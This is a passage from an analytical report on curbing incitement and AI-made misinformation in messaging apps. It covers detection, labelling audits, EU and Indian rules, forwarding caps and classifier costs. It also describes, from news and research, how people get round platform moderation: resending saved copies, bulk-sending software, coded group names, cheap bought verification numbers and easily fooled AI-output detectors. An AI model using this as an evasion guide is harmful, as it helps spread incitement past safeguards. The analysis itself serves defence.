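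People are no substitute for detection tools. In *Reality Perception Gap*, volunteers judged 22 clips and were right 55% of the time, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake. AI specialists did no better than undergraduates. In the crisis-video study, reviewers recognised only 41% of the clips from Seedance 2.0, one of the newer generators, as AI-generated.

### How often platforms label what they could identify

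Watermarks and provenance records should avoid these problems, because the software looks for a deliberately added signal. No published figures seem to exist for how many circulating AI images still have a readable watermark. The nearest evidence comes from audits of the labels that platforms show users.

*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a test by a journalist at Indicator, a publication about online deception. In early 2026, the journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. In October 2025, Indicator had found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts. Labelling had since improved overall, but not on Instagram.

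Some of the failures occurred because companies record in different ways that an image was made by AI. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), by the news-industry standards body IPTC, reports that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta had marked them in a different metadata field from the one C2PA uses. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, so near-complete coverage is possible when the AI developer and the platform cooperate.

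These were easy cases because the tools came from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and the journalist was not trying to hide anything. Someone producing incitement can choose a tool that adds no mark. AI Forensics, a European group that audits platforms, examined other people's posts and found labels on only about half of the AI content in TikTok's search results. None of these audits covered private messages on WhatsApp.

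### What an AI label does to belief and sharing

Even correct labels limit harm only by changing what people believe or share. There is fairly good evidence that they change belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a high-quality random sample of British adults. Half saw a text labelled as AI-generated, and the rest saw the same text without a label. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

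Sharing is harder to change than belief. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research that compared labels about origin ("made with AI") with labels about harm ("may mislead"). Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that gave only the origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and warnings about harm were better at discouraging them from sharing misinformation. Detecting a post's origin is not enough to apply these more useful warnings, because somebody must first judge whether its content is misleading.

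Labels can also make unlabelled falsehoods more convincing. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants judged 24 simulated social media posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and AI-made or human-made image. One group saw labels on all the AI images and a control group saw none. According to the summary of the evidence in *Unspectacular Feed*, labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they made people more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with AI images.

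Both side effects of labelling could matter during a panic. The Rainpada video used genuine photographs, so it would have had no label, and villagers used to seeing labels on fakes might have trusted it more. An unlabelled AI image would probably gain credibility in the same way, since viewers cannot tell why a label is missing. And if police illustrated a denial with an AI-generated picture, the label could lead fewer people to believe the denial.

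Participants in these studies were calmly judging posts for a researcher. A frightened parent who learns from a label that AI made a picture still does not know whether there are kidnappers in the district.

### Why origin is a poor guide to danger

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated material would have missed India's recut kidnapping film, the relabelled footage during the French riots and most of the falsehoods in EDMO's count.

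Detecting AI-made material would also flag much that is harmless. Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026) describes an AI video of an Indian politician dancing that attracted millions of views as a joke. AI Forensics found synthetic images in about a quarter of the top TikTok results for hashtags such as #health and #history.

Suppose a quarter of 10,000 images on a platform are AI-made, and ten of those 2,500 incite violence. A detector that performed as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash did on circulating images would correctly flag 1,500 AI images and wrongly flag about 120 photographs. About 93% of the flagged images would therefore be AI-made, but only about six of the 1,620, or 0.4%, would incite violence. As people use AI for more of their ordinary pictures, the share of flagged images that are AI-made will rise, but the share that incite violence will fall.

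### The European Union's Article 50

Lawmakers have nevertheless imposed new transparency duties based on whether material was made by AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out such duties, has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a late amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the Article 50 duties.

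The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out who has to do what.

- Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read, and make it detectable as AI-made. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Organisations and professionals who use AI must visibly label deepfakes, meaning realistic AI images, audio or video that could falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial responsibility.
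- Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

The EU's AI Act requires a label on only some AI-generated content, although EBU writes that all of it now needs one. According to the Commission, the Act does not cover someone who makes a deepfake in a private capacity and posts it on social media. That exempts many of the people who are likely to make or spread incitement, although the company whose tool they use must still mark the file. The labelling duty also does not cover an old video with a false caption, because AI did not make it.

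It is too early to judge compliance. *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, reported the start of the remaining marking duties on 2 December. All the major AI companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice by August, according to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026). Google had extended its watermark to text and Anthropic had announced text watermarks for all its models worldwide, while OpenAI had not yet said what it would do.

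The EU rules and a Californian law that took effect on the same day also require AI companies to offer public detectors for their own output. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested what was available that month for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. They found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. A detector that testers can easily fool is of little use to a fact-checker. The companies without detectors were not necessarily breaking EU law in August, because older systems had until December to comply.

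### India's rules on synthetic content

India puts more of the burden on platforms. It announced its rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They cover "synthetically generated information", which Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, describes as audio, images and video that AI or other software has made or altered to look real. The labelling rules therefore do not cover written rumours.

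Large platforms must ask users to declare synthetic material before publication. They must then check the declaration with "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", according to MediaNews4U (2026). An early draft required the label to cover 10% of the image, but the final rules require only that it be prominent. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026) notes that the rules prohibit some synthetic material and require labels on the rest.

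Platforms can fulfil the duty to check declarations only if they have detectors that work, and the recent tests suggest that they don't. A detector set to flag anything doubtful would put a false "AI" label on genuine footage, while one set more cautiously would let most fakes through. WhatsApp's servers cannot check files because they cannot see them.

The rule most relevant to incitement requires platforms to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order, down from 36 hours. DW reports that authorities can base an order on any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order. Because the rule has little to do with AI, an order could apply to a recut film about kidnappers as easily as to a generated one. The three hours begin when officials notify the platform, so the rule helps only if officials find the video early. Singh warns that the short deadline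 leaves little time for human review and may lead platforms to remove satire or political comment.

There appears to be no independent audit of compliance in India. *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) reports an August government statement that lists two state detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, and a portal called Sahyog for sending removal notices. Their existence does not show how many synthetic videos are labelled or how quickly platforms respond.

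### Where knowing the origin helps

Knowing a file's origin is most useful when someone presents it as a recording. If a video presented as footage of a kidnapping has a valid watermark from a video generator, a fact-checker can say within minutes that AI made or altered it, whereas finding the original of an edited photograph can take days. Fact-checkers already use watermarks this way, and some of the evidence behind *WildAIGC-Bench* consists of invisible watermarks that they found and reported.

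A faster fact-check can then help classification. Once reviewers have confirmed that a fake is inciting, a platform can add its hash to a list and block further copies, even those too compressed for an origin detector. The platform could also send a post to a reviewer when a file with an AI mark is captioned "happening now", because the two together suggest deception even though neither would be suspicious alone.

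To slow the spread of AI-generated material, an app could read a file's mark on the user's phone and apply a tighter forwarding cap to marked files. It would not need to judge their content or report anything to the company. But the cap would mostly slow jokes and greeting cards, and people who wanted to spread incitement could avoid it by using real footage. Showing recipients the file's origin would be less disruptive, though the label experiments suggest it would do little to stop people forwarding the file.

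Investigators have more time and use the information differently. A signed record can show which tool made an image and sometimes when, and the police could then ask the company that runs the tool which account was used. In a case like Ujjain, the record could show whether someone made a picture before or after the clashes began, but not who had seen it.

Signed records can also protect genuine footage. Some cameras sign a picture as they take it, which gives a witness evidence to offer when an official dismisses the recording as AI. But most witnesses will not have such a camera, and the lack of a signed record must not count against them.

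## How people get round each defence

Someone who takes a screenshot of an AI-made picture to show a friend removes its signed record without meaning to. Many other ways round a defence are also easy, familiar and often unintentional. Others take money, software or hundreds of volunteers. How much each one weakens a defence depends on what resources it needs, who can do it, and whether it also helps the next person who passes the message on.

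### Resending by hand

WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages in July 2018. Within two weeks, according to Poynter (2018), fact-checkers in Brazil had seen people save pictures and videos to their phones and send them as new messages, without the label. Sending a file this way also resets the count of forwards that WhatsApp uses to apply its tighter forwarding limits.

Melo and colleagues studied about ten million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups and found that most duplicates of flagged content had no flag. They concluded that users could easily get round WhatsApp's restrictions. However, the missing flags don't prove that users were trying to do so, because a copy that arrived through a shorter chain of forwards would also have no flag.

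People can also stay within the rules and forward the same message repeatedly. Android Police's *WhatsApp will limit viral message forwards to one chat at a time* (2020) predicted that the one-chat limit would make this "really tedious" without stopping anyone determined. If each round took ten seconds, sending a message to 100 chats would take about three minutes with a limit of five and 17 minutes with a limit of one. The extra time may lead a worried parent to stop after a few chats, but a committed vigilante could still reach all 100.

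People sometimes take an episode from Brazil in 2019 as proof that the caps fail. The education minister defended a 30% budget cut by claiming that university campuses were full of debauchery and naked people. The computer scientist Fabrício Benevenuto told Poynter (2019) that the circulation of old, out-of-context pictures of nude students rose by 950% within 24 hours of the claim. The five-chat cap was already in force, and Poynter concluded that people had found other ways to spread hoaxes.

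The episode shows that the cap did not prevent a sudden surge, but not how many people evaded the cap. A rise of 950% means 10.5 times as many copies, and under a cap of five chats per forward, a picture can reach 25 chats in two steps. Ordinary forwarding could have produced the whole surge, especially if few copies had been circulating the day before.

### Software and organised volunteers

Political campaigns in India soon paid for ways round WhatsApp's limits. A marketer in Delhi told Reuters that he had run a $14 program around the clock, sending up to 100,000 messages a day for two members of the ruling party, the BJP (*In India election, a $14 software tool helps overcome WhatsApp controls*, 2019). Another company offered to send 100,000 messages for $115. Some party workers used unofficial copies of the app that ignored its limits, and one team said it could easily reach 6,000 people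 a day this way. When WhatsApp banned a number, volunteers signed up again with a new SIM card. Reuters could not establish how common these practices were, and found no evidence that party leaders had ordered them.

A large organisation may not need software to get round forwarding limits. According to The Wire's summary of a Washington Post investigation, a BJP insider said the party kept its messages spreading after the 2018 limits through organisational discipline. One local organiser led a cell of nine volunteers, three of them graphic designers. If a hundred volunteers each forward a message once to five different groups, it reaches 500 groups without anyone breaking a rule.

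*From Fake News to Real Protests* (Kansaon, Melo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13 million messages from 1,444 political WhatsApp groups around Brazil's 2022 election. It found coordinated accounts that spread news links, many from misinformation sites, and helped organise attacks and protests against the result. A summary of the paper on the researcher Fabio Giglietto's website says that 1,575 accounts repeatedly posted the same material within a minute of one another. They sent 58.9% of their coordinated messages directly, without the forward button, so a forwarding cap would not have affected those messages. A message naming the New York hotel where Supreme Court judges were staying reached 102 groups, and people then harassed the judges in person.

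These accounts came to the researchers' attention because they were coordinated, so the 58.9% is poor evidence about ordinary users. It suggests, though, that a cap is a weak defence against a disciplined campaign.

WhatsApp's main response to such campaigns is to ban accounts for how they behave, which it can do without reading their messages. In 2019 it told HuffPost India that it was removing over two million accounts a month for bulk or automated behaviour. It did not say how many it missed, or how many messages the banned accounts had already sent. In their simulation study, Melo and colleagues proposed temporarily restricting how much suspicious accounts can forward and broadcast, a milder measure that would do less harm to users the company suspected by mistake.

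### Audiences that need no forwarding

In 2018 Daniels argued that WhatsApp was very different from a broadcasting service because reaching a million people would require creating over 4,000 groups. That argument is much weaker now, given the later group sizes that *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil* reports for WhatsApp and its rival Telegram.

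| Service | Largest group | Full groups needed to reach a million people |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp in 2018 | 256 people | About 4,000 |
| WhatsApp by 2024 | 1,024 people | About 980 |
| Telegram by 2024 | 200,000 people | 5 |

Both apps offer channels, which can reach more people than groups or WhatsApp's communities. The most popular channels have millions of followers, and a channel's owner can post to all of them without anyone forwarding the message.

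Building a large audience takes time, and moving one to another app means persuading people to follow. Telegram's larger groups are therefore much more useful to an established political movement than to someone who wants to warn a village's parents about kidnappers tonight. That person gains little from Telegram because the parents are already in the village's WhatsApp group.

WhatsApp channels and Telegram's groups and channels can reach large audiences, but they are not end-to-end encrypted, so the companies can inspect what people post there. Someone who opens a channel to get round a forwarding cap is therefore easier to catch with content classification, if the company is willing to use it.

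### Getting past a classifier

Some people replace words that a filter might recognise. In 2021 NBC News reported that anti-vaccine groups on Facebook had changed their names to things like "Dance Party" to avoid detection. Such codes work better within a committed group than in a rumour meant to frighten strangers within hours, because newcomers don't understand them.

Implied threats, such as the message about the bus stand, need no code words to get past a filter, and their authors may not know that the filter exists. People who write in a language the platform's software handles badly also evade it by writing normally. In both cases, evasion takes no effort and may be unintentional.

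Altering a known picture or video does not always prevent its detection. To follow messages between Indian groups, Liu and colleagues used hashes that still matched after someone had cropped or re-encoded a file, and a similar technique for slightly reworded text. A platform can do the same, but these methods do not work for a rumour that someone retells in different words or films again.

The marks that identify AI-made material are easier to lose, as happened to the AI flag on the picture of the elderly couple in Paris. A file passed along by several ordinary users may therefore arrive without a flag, even though none of them tried to hide its origin.

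### How vaccine misinformation survived Facebook's removals

Even if a platform finds the right posts, its own structure can help people get round the removals. In late 2020 Facebook began removing large anti-vaccine pages and false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups about vaccines until February 2022. It used data from the year before the removals to project what would have happened without them, and compared anti-vaccine pages and groups with pro-vaccine ones.

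Facebook removed 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the 92 anti-vaccine groups. Posts fell sharply, but engagement (likes, comments, shares and other reactions) did not.

| | Posts, compared with the projection | Engagement, compared with the projection | 95% confidence interval for engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 51% lower | 27% lower | 72% lower to 90% higher |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 68% lower | 33% higher | 5% higher to 69% higher |

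The result for pages is too uncertain to rule out a large fall in engagement, but the result for groups is firmer. The groups made a third as many posts as projected, yet those posts received more total engagement than projected, so the average post got about four times the projected amount. Engagement with pro-vaccine groups may also have risen, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The removals therefore may not have caused the rise, but they did not produce the fall that Facebook presumably wanted.

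Broniatowski and colleagues attribute this to how Facebook is built. Pages link to one another and can run groups. Several pages and groups often posted the same link within 33 seconds of each other, so if Facebook deleted one copy, others remained. The removals broke up this network, but new groups reconnected the pieces. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which moderated less, became roughly three times as common. Claims about severe reactions to the new vaccines also took up a larger share of posts on pages. The researchers suspect that page owners favoured claims that Facebook's rules did not yet cover.

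They also suggest that users adapted to a change in the feed. After Facebook stopped counting angry reactions when ranking posts, those reactions became about half as common on anti-vaccine posts, and other reactions became more common. This evidence is weaker, because a fall in one kind of reaction automatically raises the share of the others.

The whole study has a timing problem because the first COVID-19 vaccines became available just as the removals began. Interest in vaccines would have grown anyway, and the comparison with pro-vaccine pages can only partly correct for this. The study also measured engagement, not how many people saw the posts.

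An audience that wants material inciting violence will probably find it again after a platform removes it, so removal may have little lasting effect on a permanent hate movement. But Facebook's anti-vaccine audience had 15 months to regroup, and a kidnapping panic can be much shorter. A removal that people get round after a week could still save someone's life if the panic ends before then.

### What the next sender inherits

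Suppose someone spends an hour finding a version of an inciting video that a classifier doesn't recognise. If 10,000 people then share that version, they all evade the classifier with no extra effort, and mostly without knowing it. Under a forwarding cap, each of them would have to make an extra effort to exceed the limit. Many wouldn't, judging by Twitter's 2020 experiment, in which adding one step reduced sharing by a fifth.

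| Way round | Who can do it | Cost | Does it help the next sender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding repeatedly by hand | Anyone | Seconds for each extra round | No |
| Sending a saved copy as new | Anyone | Seconds | Yes, for the next few forwards |
| Bulk-sending software | Anyone with some money and spare phone numbers | About a tenth of a cent per message in India in 2019 | Yes, for the next few forwards |
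| Coded language | People who share the code | Outsiders don't understand it | Yes, within the group |
| A new wording or a new video | Anyone, sometimes by accident | From nothing to several attempts | Yes, until the platform recognises it |

The two defences therefore differ, but not completely. When someone sends a saved copy as new, its forwarding count starts low, so the recipients can also forward it more freely. After a few forwards the count builds up again, and someone has to send another saved copy as new to lower it.

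When many people use the same method to get past a classifier, it can also stop working for all of them at once. After reviewers identify the new video, a platform that can read its users' posts can block every matching copy, including those from people who never meant to evade anything. It has no comparable way to undo thousands of separate decisions to forward a message by hand. The danger with the new video is that it can spread for hours before reviewers notice it.

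### The price of a fake account

Automated accounts threaten the main advantage of friction, because a program can keep repeating a tedious task. But each account needs a phone number that can receive a verification code, and researchers at Cambridge have tracked what sellers charge for these numbers. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) puts the usual price at under 30 US cents, which Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calls "absolutely trivial". WhatsApp is more expensive than most platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives worldwide averages for the year to July 2025 of $1.02 for WhatsApp, $0.89 for Telegram, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.08 for Facebook's owner, Meta.

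The number of messages an account can send before the platform bans it matters more than the price of the account. At $1.02 per WhatsApp account, the accounts needed to send 100,000 messages cost about $100 if WhatsApp bans each one after 1,000 messages, and about $10,000 if it bans each one after ten. A national party could pay either sum, but $10,000 would deter many local agitators.

Automation also weakens a forwarding cap less than it seems to, because it replaces only the campaign's own senders. Suppose a cap holds a rumour's reproduction number at 0.6. Each person whom the campaign gets to forward the rumour then leads to an average of 2.5 forwarders, including that first person. A hundred such people lead to 250 forwarders, and 10,000 lead to 25,000. The campaign can reach a larger audience, but only by continuing to recruit forwarders itself. Without the cap, at a reproduction number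 of 1.5, a few early forwarders could start a cascade that grows by itself.

A bought account also has no friends, so it lacks the trust between sender and recipient that helped the kidnapping rumours spread. Fake accounts are probably most useful in public political groups, where most members are strangers.

Registration rules seem to affect the price of a verification. Across all platforms, the average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. It expects higher prices to discourage abuse, but a price index cannot show whether they do.

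National rules should matter more on WhatsApp and Telegram than on Facebook, because users of the messaging apps can see an account's country from its phone number. In the month before each of 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp accounts and 12% for Telegram accounts. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook accounts. They think prices rose on the messaging apps because campaigns were buying local numbers.

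However, sellers adapt to the rules. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling other countries' numbers. The numbers vary in quality, largely because platforms can recognise many virtual ones. The researchers verified American Facebook accounts in 21% of attempts with one large provider and over 90% with another. Identity checks don't stop the trade either. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a wholesaler of TikTok accounts that advertises some as already having passed China's real-name check.

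Stricter identity checks would also help a government find out who owns an account. In a country like Myanmar, where supporters of the army have published the names of its opponents, that could endanger people who have never incited violence.

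## What changes when generation is nearly free

A campaign that buys accounts also needs content to send from them. Generating the text of a rumour now costs less than sending it, while a convincing picture costs a few cents and a short video a dollar or two. Whether cheap generation favours friction or content classification depends less on these prices than on how many people first receive each new message and how willing they are to pass it on.

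### What text, pictures and video cost

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures what it costs to reach a given score on a test. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year after two years.

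How fast prices fall depends heavily on the measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. According to Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Epoch's tests cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the 13-fold figure does not measure the cost of a persuasive rumour or a realistic video. Image prices have behaved differently. Google charges $0.04 per picture for both Imagen 3 and its successor, Imagen 4, though the newer model's pictures are presumably better.

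Current prices matter more for incitement than the price trend. The table uses Google's list prices from late November 2026. Companies charge for text by the token, a fragment of about four characters in English.

| Material | List price | Cost of one example |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a small model | $1.50 per million tokens | $0.00015 for a rumour of 400 characters |
| Picture from the cheapest image model | $0.02 each | $0.02 |
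| Speech translated into another language | About $0.04 a minute | $0.04 for a one-minute voiceover |
| Video with sound from the cheapest video model | $0.05 a second | $1.50 for 30 seconds |
| Video with sound from a better model | $0.40 a second | $12 for 30 seconds |

At these prices, 100,000 different rumours would cost about $15 to write. In 2019, an Indian company offered to send 100,000 WhatsApp messages for $115. If writing became free, the total would fall only from $130 to $115, so further price cuts for text will make little difference to such a campaign. Cheaper video would matter more, because a different clip for each of 1,000 villages would still cost at least $1,500.

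Google's filters also block some requests. But people can run open models on their own computers, where no company can refuse their requests.

### More AI fakes, but no clear rise in incitement

Nobody appears to have measured how much incitement AI produces, so the best evidence concerns misinformation in general. Counts from European fact-checkers have fluctuated rather than risen steadily. EDMO (2025) reported a record share of articles about AI-made or AI-altered content in October 2025, and EDMO (2026) reported the higher December record mentioned above. The share then dropped in May 2026 and recovered in June.

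| Month | Fact-checking articles | About AI content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

If AI prices fell at Epoch's rate, they dropped by more than four fifths between October and June, yet fact-checkers published the same number of articles about AI content in both months. This is weak evidence that supply did not rise, because fact-checkers can write only a limited number of articles. The content also varied. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes June's increase mainly to fake videos of football fans, many of them sexualised. Other fakes that month showed a Danish school class at Muslim prayer and a Paris street supposedly wrecked by migrants.

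A longer series of fact-checks shows an upward trend in AI cases. According to Agência Brasil (2026), the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa examined 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages and found that 81.2% of the AI cases dated from January 2024 or later. The increase is consistent with the arrival of good image and video generators, though fact-checkers may also have started looking for AI more often.

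Two studies of X cover far more posts. Both rely on Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to misleading posts and rate those written by others. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers about 150,000 posts with misleading images or videos, up to January 2026. The number of AI-made items, especially videos, rose, with jumps around the release of new generators. But AI accounted for only 16% of the misleading images and 13% of the videos over the whole period. Real material with a false description made up 60% of the images and 76% of the videos.

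AI images and videos were more likely than other posts to become very popular. Among the top 1% of posts each month, AI images were 1.56 times as common as in the whole collection, and AI videos 1.25 times. Much of this popularity came from likes, while people were more likely to repost or argue about real footage with false captions. Likes can lead a feed's algorithm to show a post to more people, but they don't help a message spread on WhatsApp.

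In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) compared 6,024 AI-generated posts with about 76,000 other misleading posts from 2023 and 2024. After adjusting for topic, media type and account size, they found that AI posts received about 16% more reposts and 12% more views. A language model rated 77% of the AI posts and 62% of the others as hard to believe, and about 5% of each group as highly harmful.

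Both studies miss fakes that nobody corrected, which could include the most convincing ones. The studies suggest that AI has increased the volume of misleading material and modestly increased its reach per post, but neither provides evidence of a large volume of incitement.

### One message under three caps

A simple model shows when an increase of that size would matter. Suppose each person who receives a message forwards it with probability *p*, to *k* chats with *g* new readers in each. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the reproduction number is

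*R* = *p* × *k* × *g*

and a forwarding cap limits *k*. If *R* is below 1, one person who receives the message from its source leads to 1 + *R* + *R*² + … people in all, including that person. The sum equals 1/(1 − *R*). The table assumes ten new readers per chat and people who use the whole cap.

| Cap | *R* if 1.5% forward | People reached in all | *R* if 4% forward | People reached in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
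| 20 chats | 3 | Keeps growing | 8 | Keeps growing |
| 5 chats | 0.75 | 4 | 2 | Keeps growing |
| 1 chat | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

An ordinary rumour, which 1.5% of readers forward, grows when the cap is 20 chats but fades when it is five. A frightening rumour that 4% forward still grows with a cap of five. A message grows if *p* is above 1/(*k* × *g*), which is 0.5% with a cap of 20, 2% with a cap of five and 10% with a cap of one.

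Each person in this model has one chance to forward a message, whereas users in Melo's simulation never lost interest, so a cap could only delay the spread. Real behaviour is probably closer to one chance, but the model overstates how well caps work by assuming only ten new readers per chat. With 100, even a cap of one gives the ordinary rumour an *R* of 1.5.

Small changes in *p* have large effects near the threshold. If AI made people 16% more likely to forward the ordinary rumour, *p* would rise from 1.5% to 1.74%. With a cap of five, *R* would rise from 0.75 to 0.87, and the number of people reached would nearly double, from 4 to 7.7. With a cap of one, the number reached would barely change. This calculation probably overstates the effect of the increase that Drolsbach and colleagues found, because they counted all of a post's reposts, including those that followed from earlier ones.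 A smaller rise in each reader's willingness to forward it could have produced the same total.

### A hundred times as many messages

If a campaign replaces ten messages with 1,000, and each first reaches 100 new people, the number of people first reached rises from 1,000 to 100,000. With a cap of five, the total rises from 4,000 to 400,000, counting anyone who receives two messages twice. With a cap of one, it rises from about 1,200 to 118,000. The tighter cap still prevents about 70% of the exposure, but the remaining exposure is a hundred times as large as before.

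A campaign that can generate messages cheaply still needs a way to reach the 99,000 extra people. With the same accounts and contacts, it can only send more messages to the original 1,000, who may read a few and ignore or block the rest. The number of people it initially reaches depends on followers, group memberships and bought accounts, and AI has made those cheaper only indirectly, for example by running the accounts.

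Generating many messages also helps someone find the rare one that readers forward often enough to keep it spreading. Suppose, for illustration, that one rumour in 1,000 is alarming enough for more than 2% of readers to forward it, so that it grows despite a cap of five. Someone who writes five rumours has about a 0.5% chance of producing at least one like this. Someone who generates 5,000 has a 99% chance, and the text costs less than a dollar. The author doesn't need to predict which rumour will succeed, because readers select it by forwarding it.

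A tighter cap makes this search harder. With a cap of one, more than 10% of readers have to forward the rumour, and versions that persuasive are presumably much rarer. I know of no reason to think the difference is small, but its size is a guess because researchers have not published the distribution of *p* across versions of a rumour.

### What a fresh variant gains

WhatsApp's strictest limits apply only after people have forwarded a message, and the forward count for each new variant starts at zero. That can raise *k* from one to five. For the ordinary rumour, *R* goes back up from 0.15 to 0.75, and the number of people reached per first recipient rises from 1.2 to as many as 4.

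The variant's gain depends on which WhatsApp rule applies as the counter rises. The table assumes every chat is a group, so the 2022 rule applies.

| Rule | People reached if 1.5% forward | People reached if 4% forward |
|---|---|---|
| Five chats at every step | 4 | Keeps growing |
| 2020 rule: five chats for five forwards, then one | 3.3 | 84 |
| 2022 rule: five chats for the first forward, then one | 1.9 | 4.3 |
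| One chat at every step | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The 2022 rule removes most of the advantage of a fresh variant. This matters most for the frightening rumour, which reaches 84 people per first recipient under the older rule and about four under the 2022 rule. A campaign can still release another variant every hour, but it has to get each one to its first readers itself instead of relying on the previous variant's audience.

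Starting the cap at one chat even for original messages would remove the advantage altogether. It would also slow a resident's own warning about a flood, which is a serious drawback on an ordinary day.

### Classifying a hundredfold increase

The same increase unexpectedly improves a classifier's precision. In the earlier example, a billion messages included 10,000 that incited violence, and a classifier with 90% recall wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones. Its precision would be much higher if a million of the billion messages incited violence.

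| | 10,000 inciting messages | 1 million inciting messages |
|---|---|---|
| Inciting messages flagged | 9,000 | 900,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| Precision | 0.9% | 47% |
| Inciting messages missed | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Precision improves because there is more incitement to find, while the number of false alarms stays the same. In the earlier example, the share of flags that are correct after the second check, by a language model, would rise to 99%. A platform could reasonably delete the messages still flagged without waiting for a human reviewer.

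But the better precision does not protect people who receive the messages the classifiers miss. The first classifier alone would now miss 100,000 inciting messages, and the two together would miss 190,000. To keep misses at the original 1,000, the first classifier would need a recall of 99.9%.

Precision would not improve if AI increased harmless messages as quickly as inciting ones. A hundred times as many greeting cards, jokes and advertisements would produce 100 million false alarms, and the share of correct flags would stay below 1%. An increase in both kinds of message is at least as plausible as an increase in incitement alone, since most people use image generators for harmless purposes.

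### Is attention really the scarce resource?

These calculations are relevant to a common argument for friction, that cheap generation changes the supply of content but not the people who spread it. This argument has four premises.

- In private chats, a message spreads only if people read it and choose to pass it on.
- People do not gain attention or become more willing to forward when content becomes cheaper.
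- Friction acts on forwarding, so it keeps its effect on each message however many there are.
- Classification acts on content, which anyone can now vary endlessly, so its recall will fall.

The premise about private chats mostly holds for a village WhatsApp group. It holds less well on public feeds, where an algorithm can show a post to people who follow nobody involved, and even less well on channels.

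People's attention is limited, but that doesn't favour friction in particular. If people read and forward the same number of alarming messages however many exist, extra messages displace one another, and total exposure stays about the same whether the platform uses friction, classification or neither. The most alarming variants may also displace milder ones, so the average forwarded message could become more dangerous even if people forward no more messages than before.

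As volume grows, friction keeps its effect on each message, at least while people do the forwarding, and so does a classifier with constant recall. If the classifier catches 90% of inciting messages, it stops that share from spreading whether there are 10,000 or a million. A larger volume alone therefore harms both defences equally, and the argument depends on its last premise, that new variants reduce recall.

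### Classifiers get cheaper too

Platforms can buy the same technology to check messages. For example, a platform could use Google's small text model to compare each message with a policy, using about 600 tokens of input and a ten-token answer. At list prices, each check would cost about $0.00017, roughly the cost of writing the rumour.

Generating a million inciting messages costs about $150, while checking a billion messages with a language model to find them costs about $165,000. A large platform could afford that, and it could cut the cost by more than 99% if a simpler classifier checked every message first and sent only the suspicious ones to the language model. If AI prices keep falling, the costs of generating and checking messages will fall together.

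The defender has the advantage with pictures. Google charges $0.00012 to compute an image's embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. Generating even the cheapest picture costs more than a hundred times as much. For a 30-second clip, embedding one frame per second costs about 2.4 cents, compared with $1.50 to make the clip. After reviewers have judged one fake, a platform could use embeddings to look for other versions that ordinary hash matching would miss.

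Variants of a rumour also share a story, even when their images and wording differ. A thousand versions of a rumour about kidnappers in a red car still have to mention the kidnappers and the car, or nobody will go looking for it. A model that classifies posts by meaning could recognise the story in every version. A campaign can also switch to a completely different accusation, but then it has to frighten people all over again.

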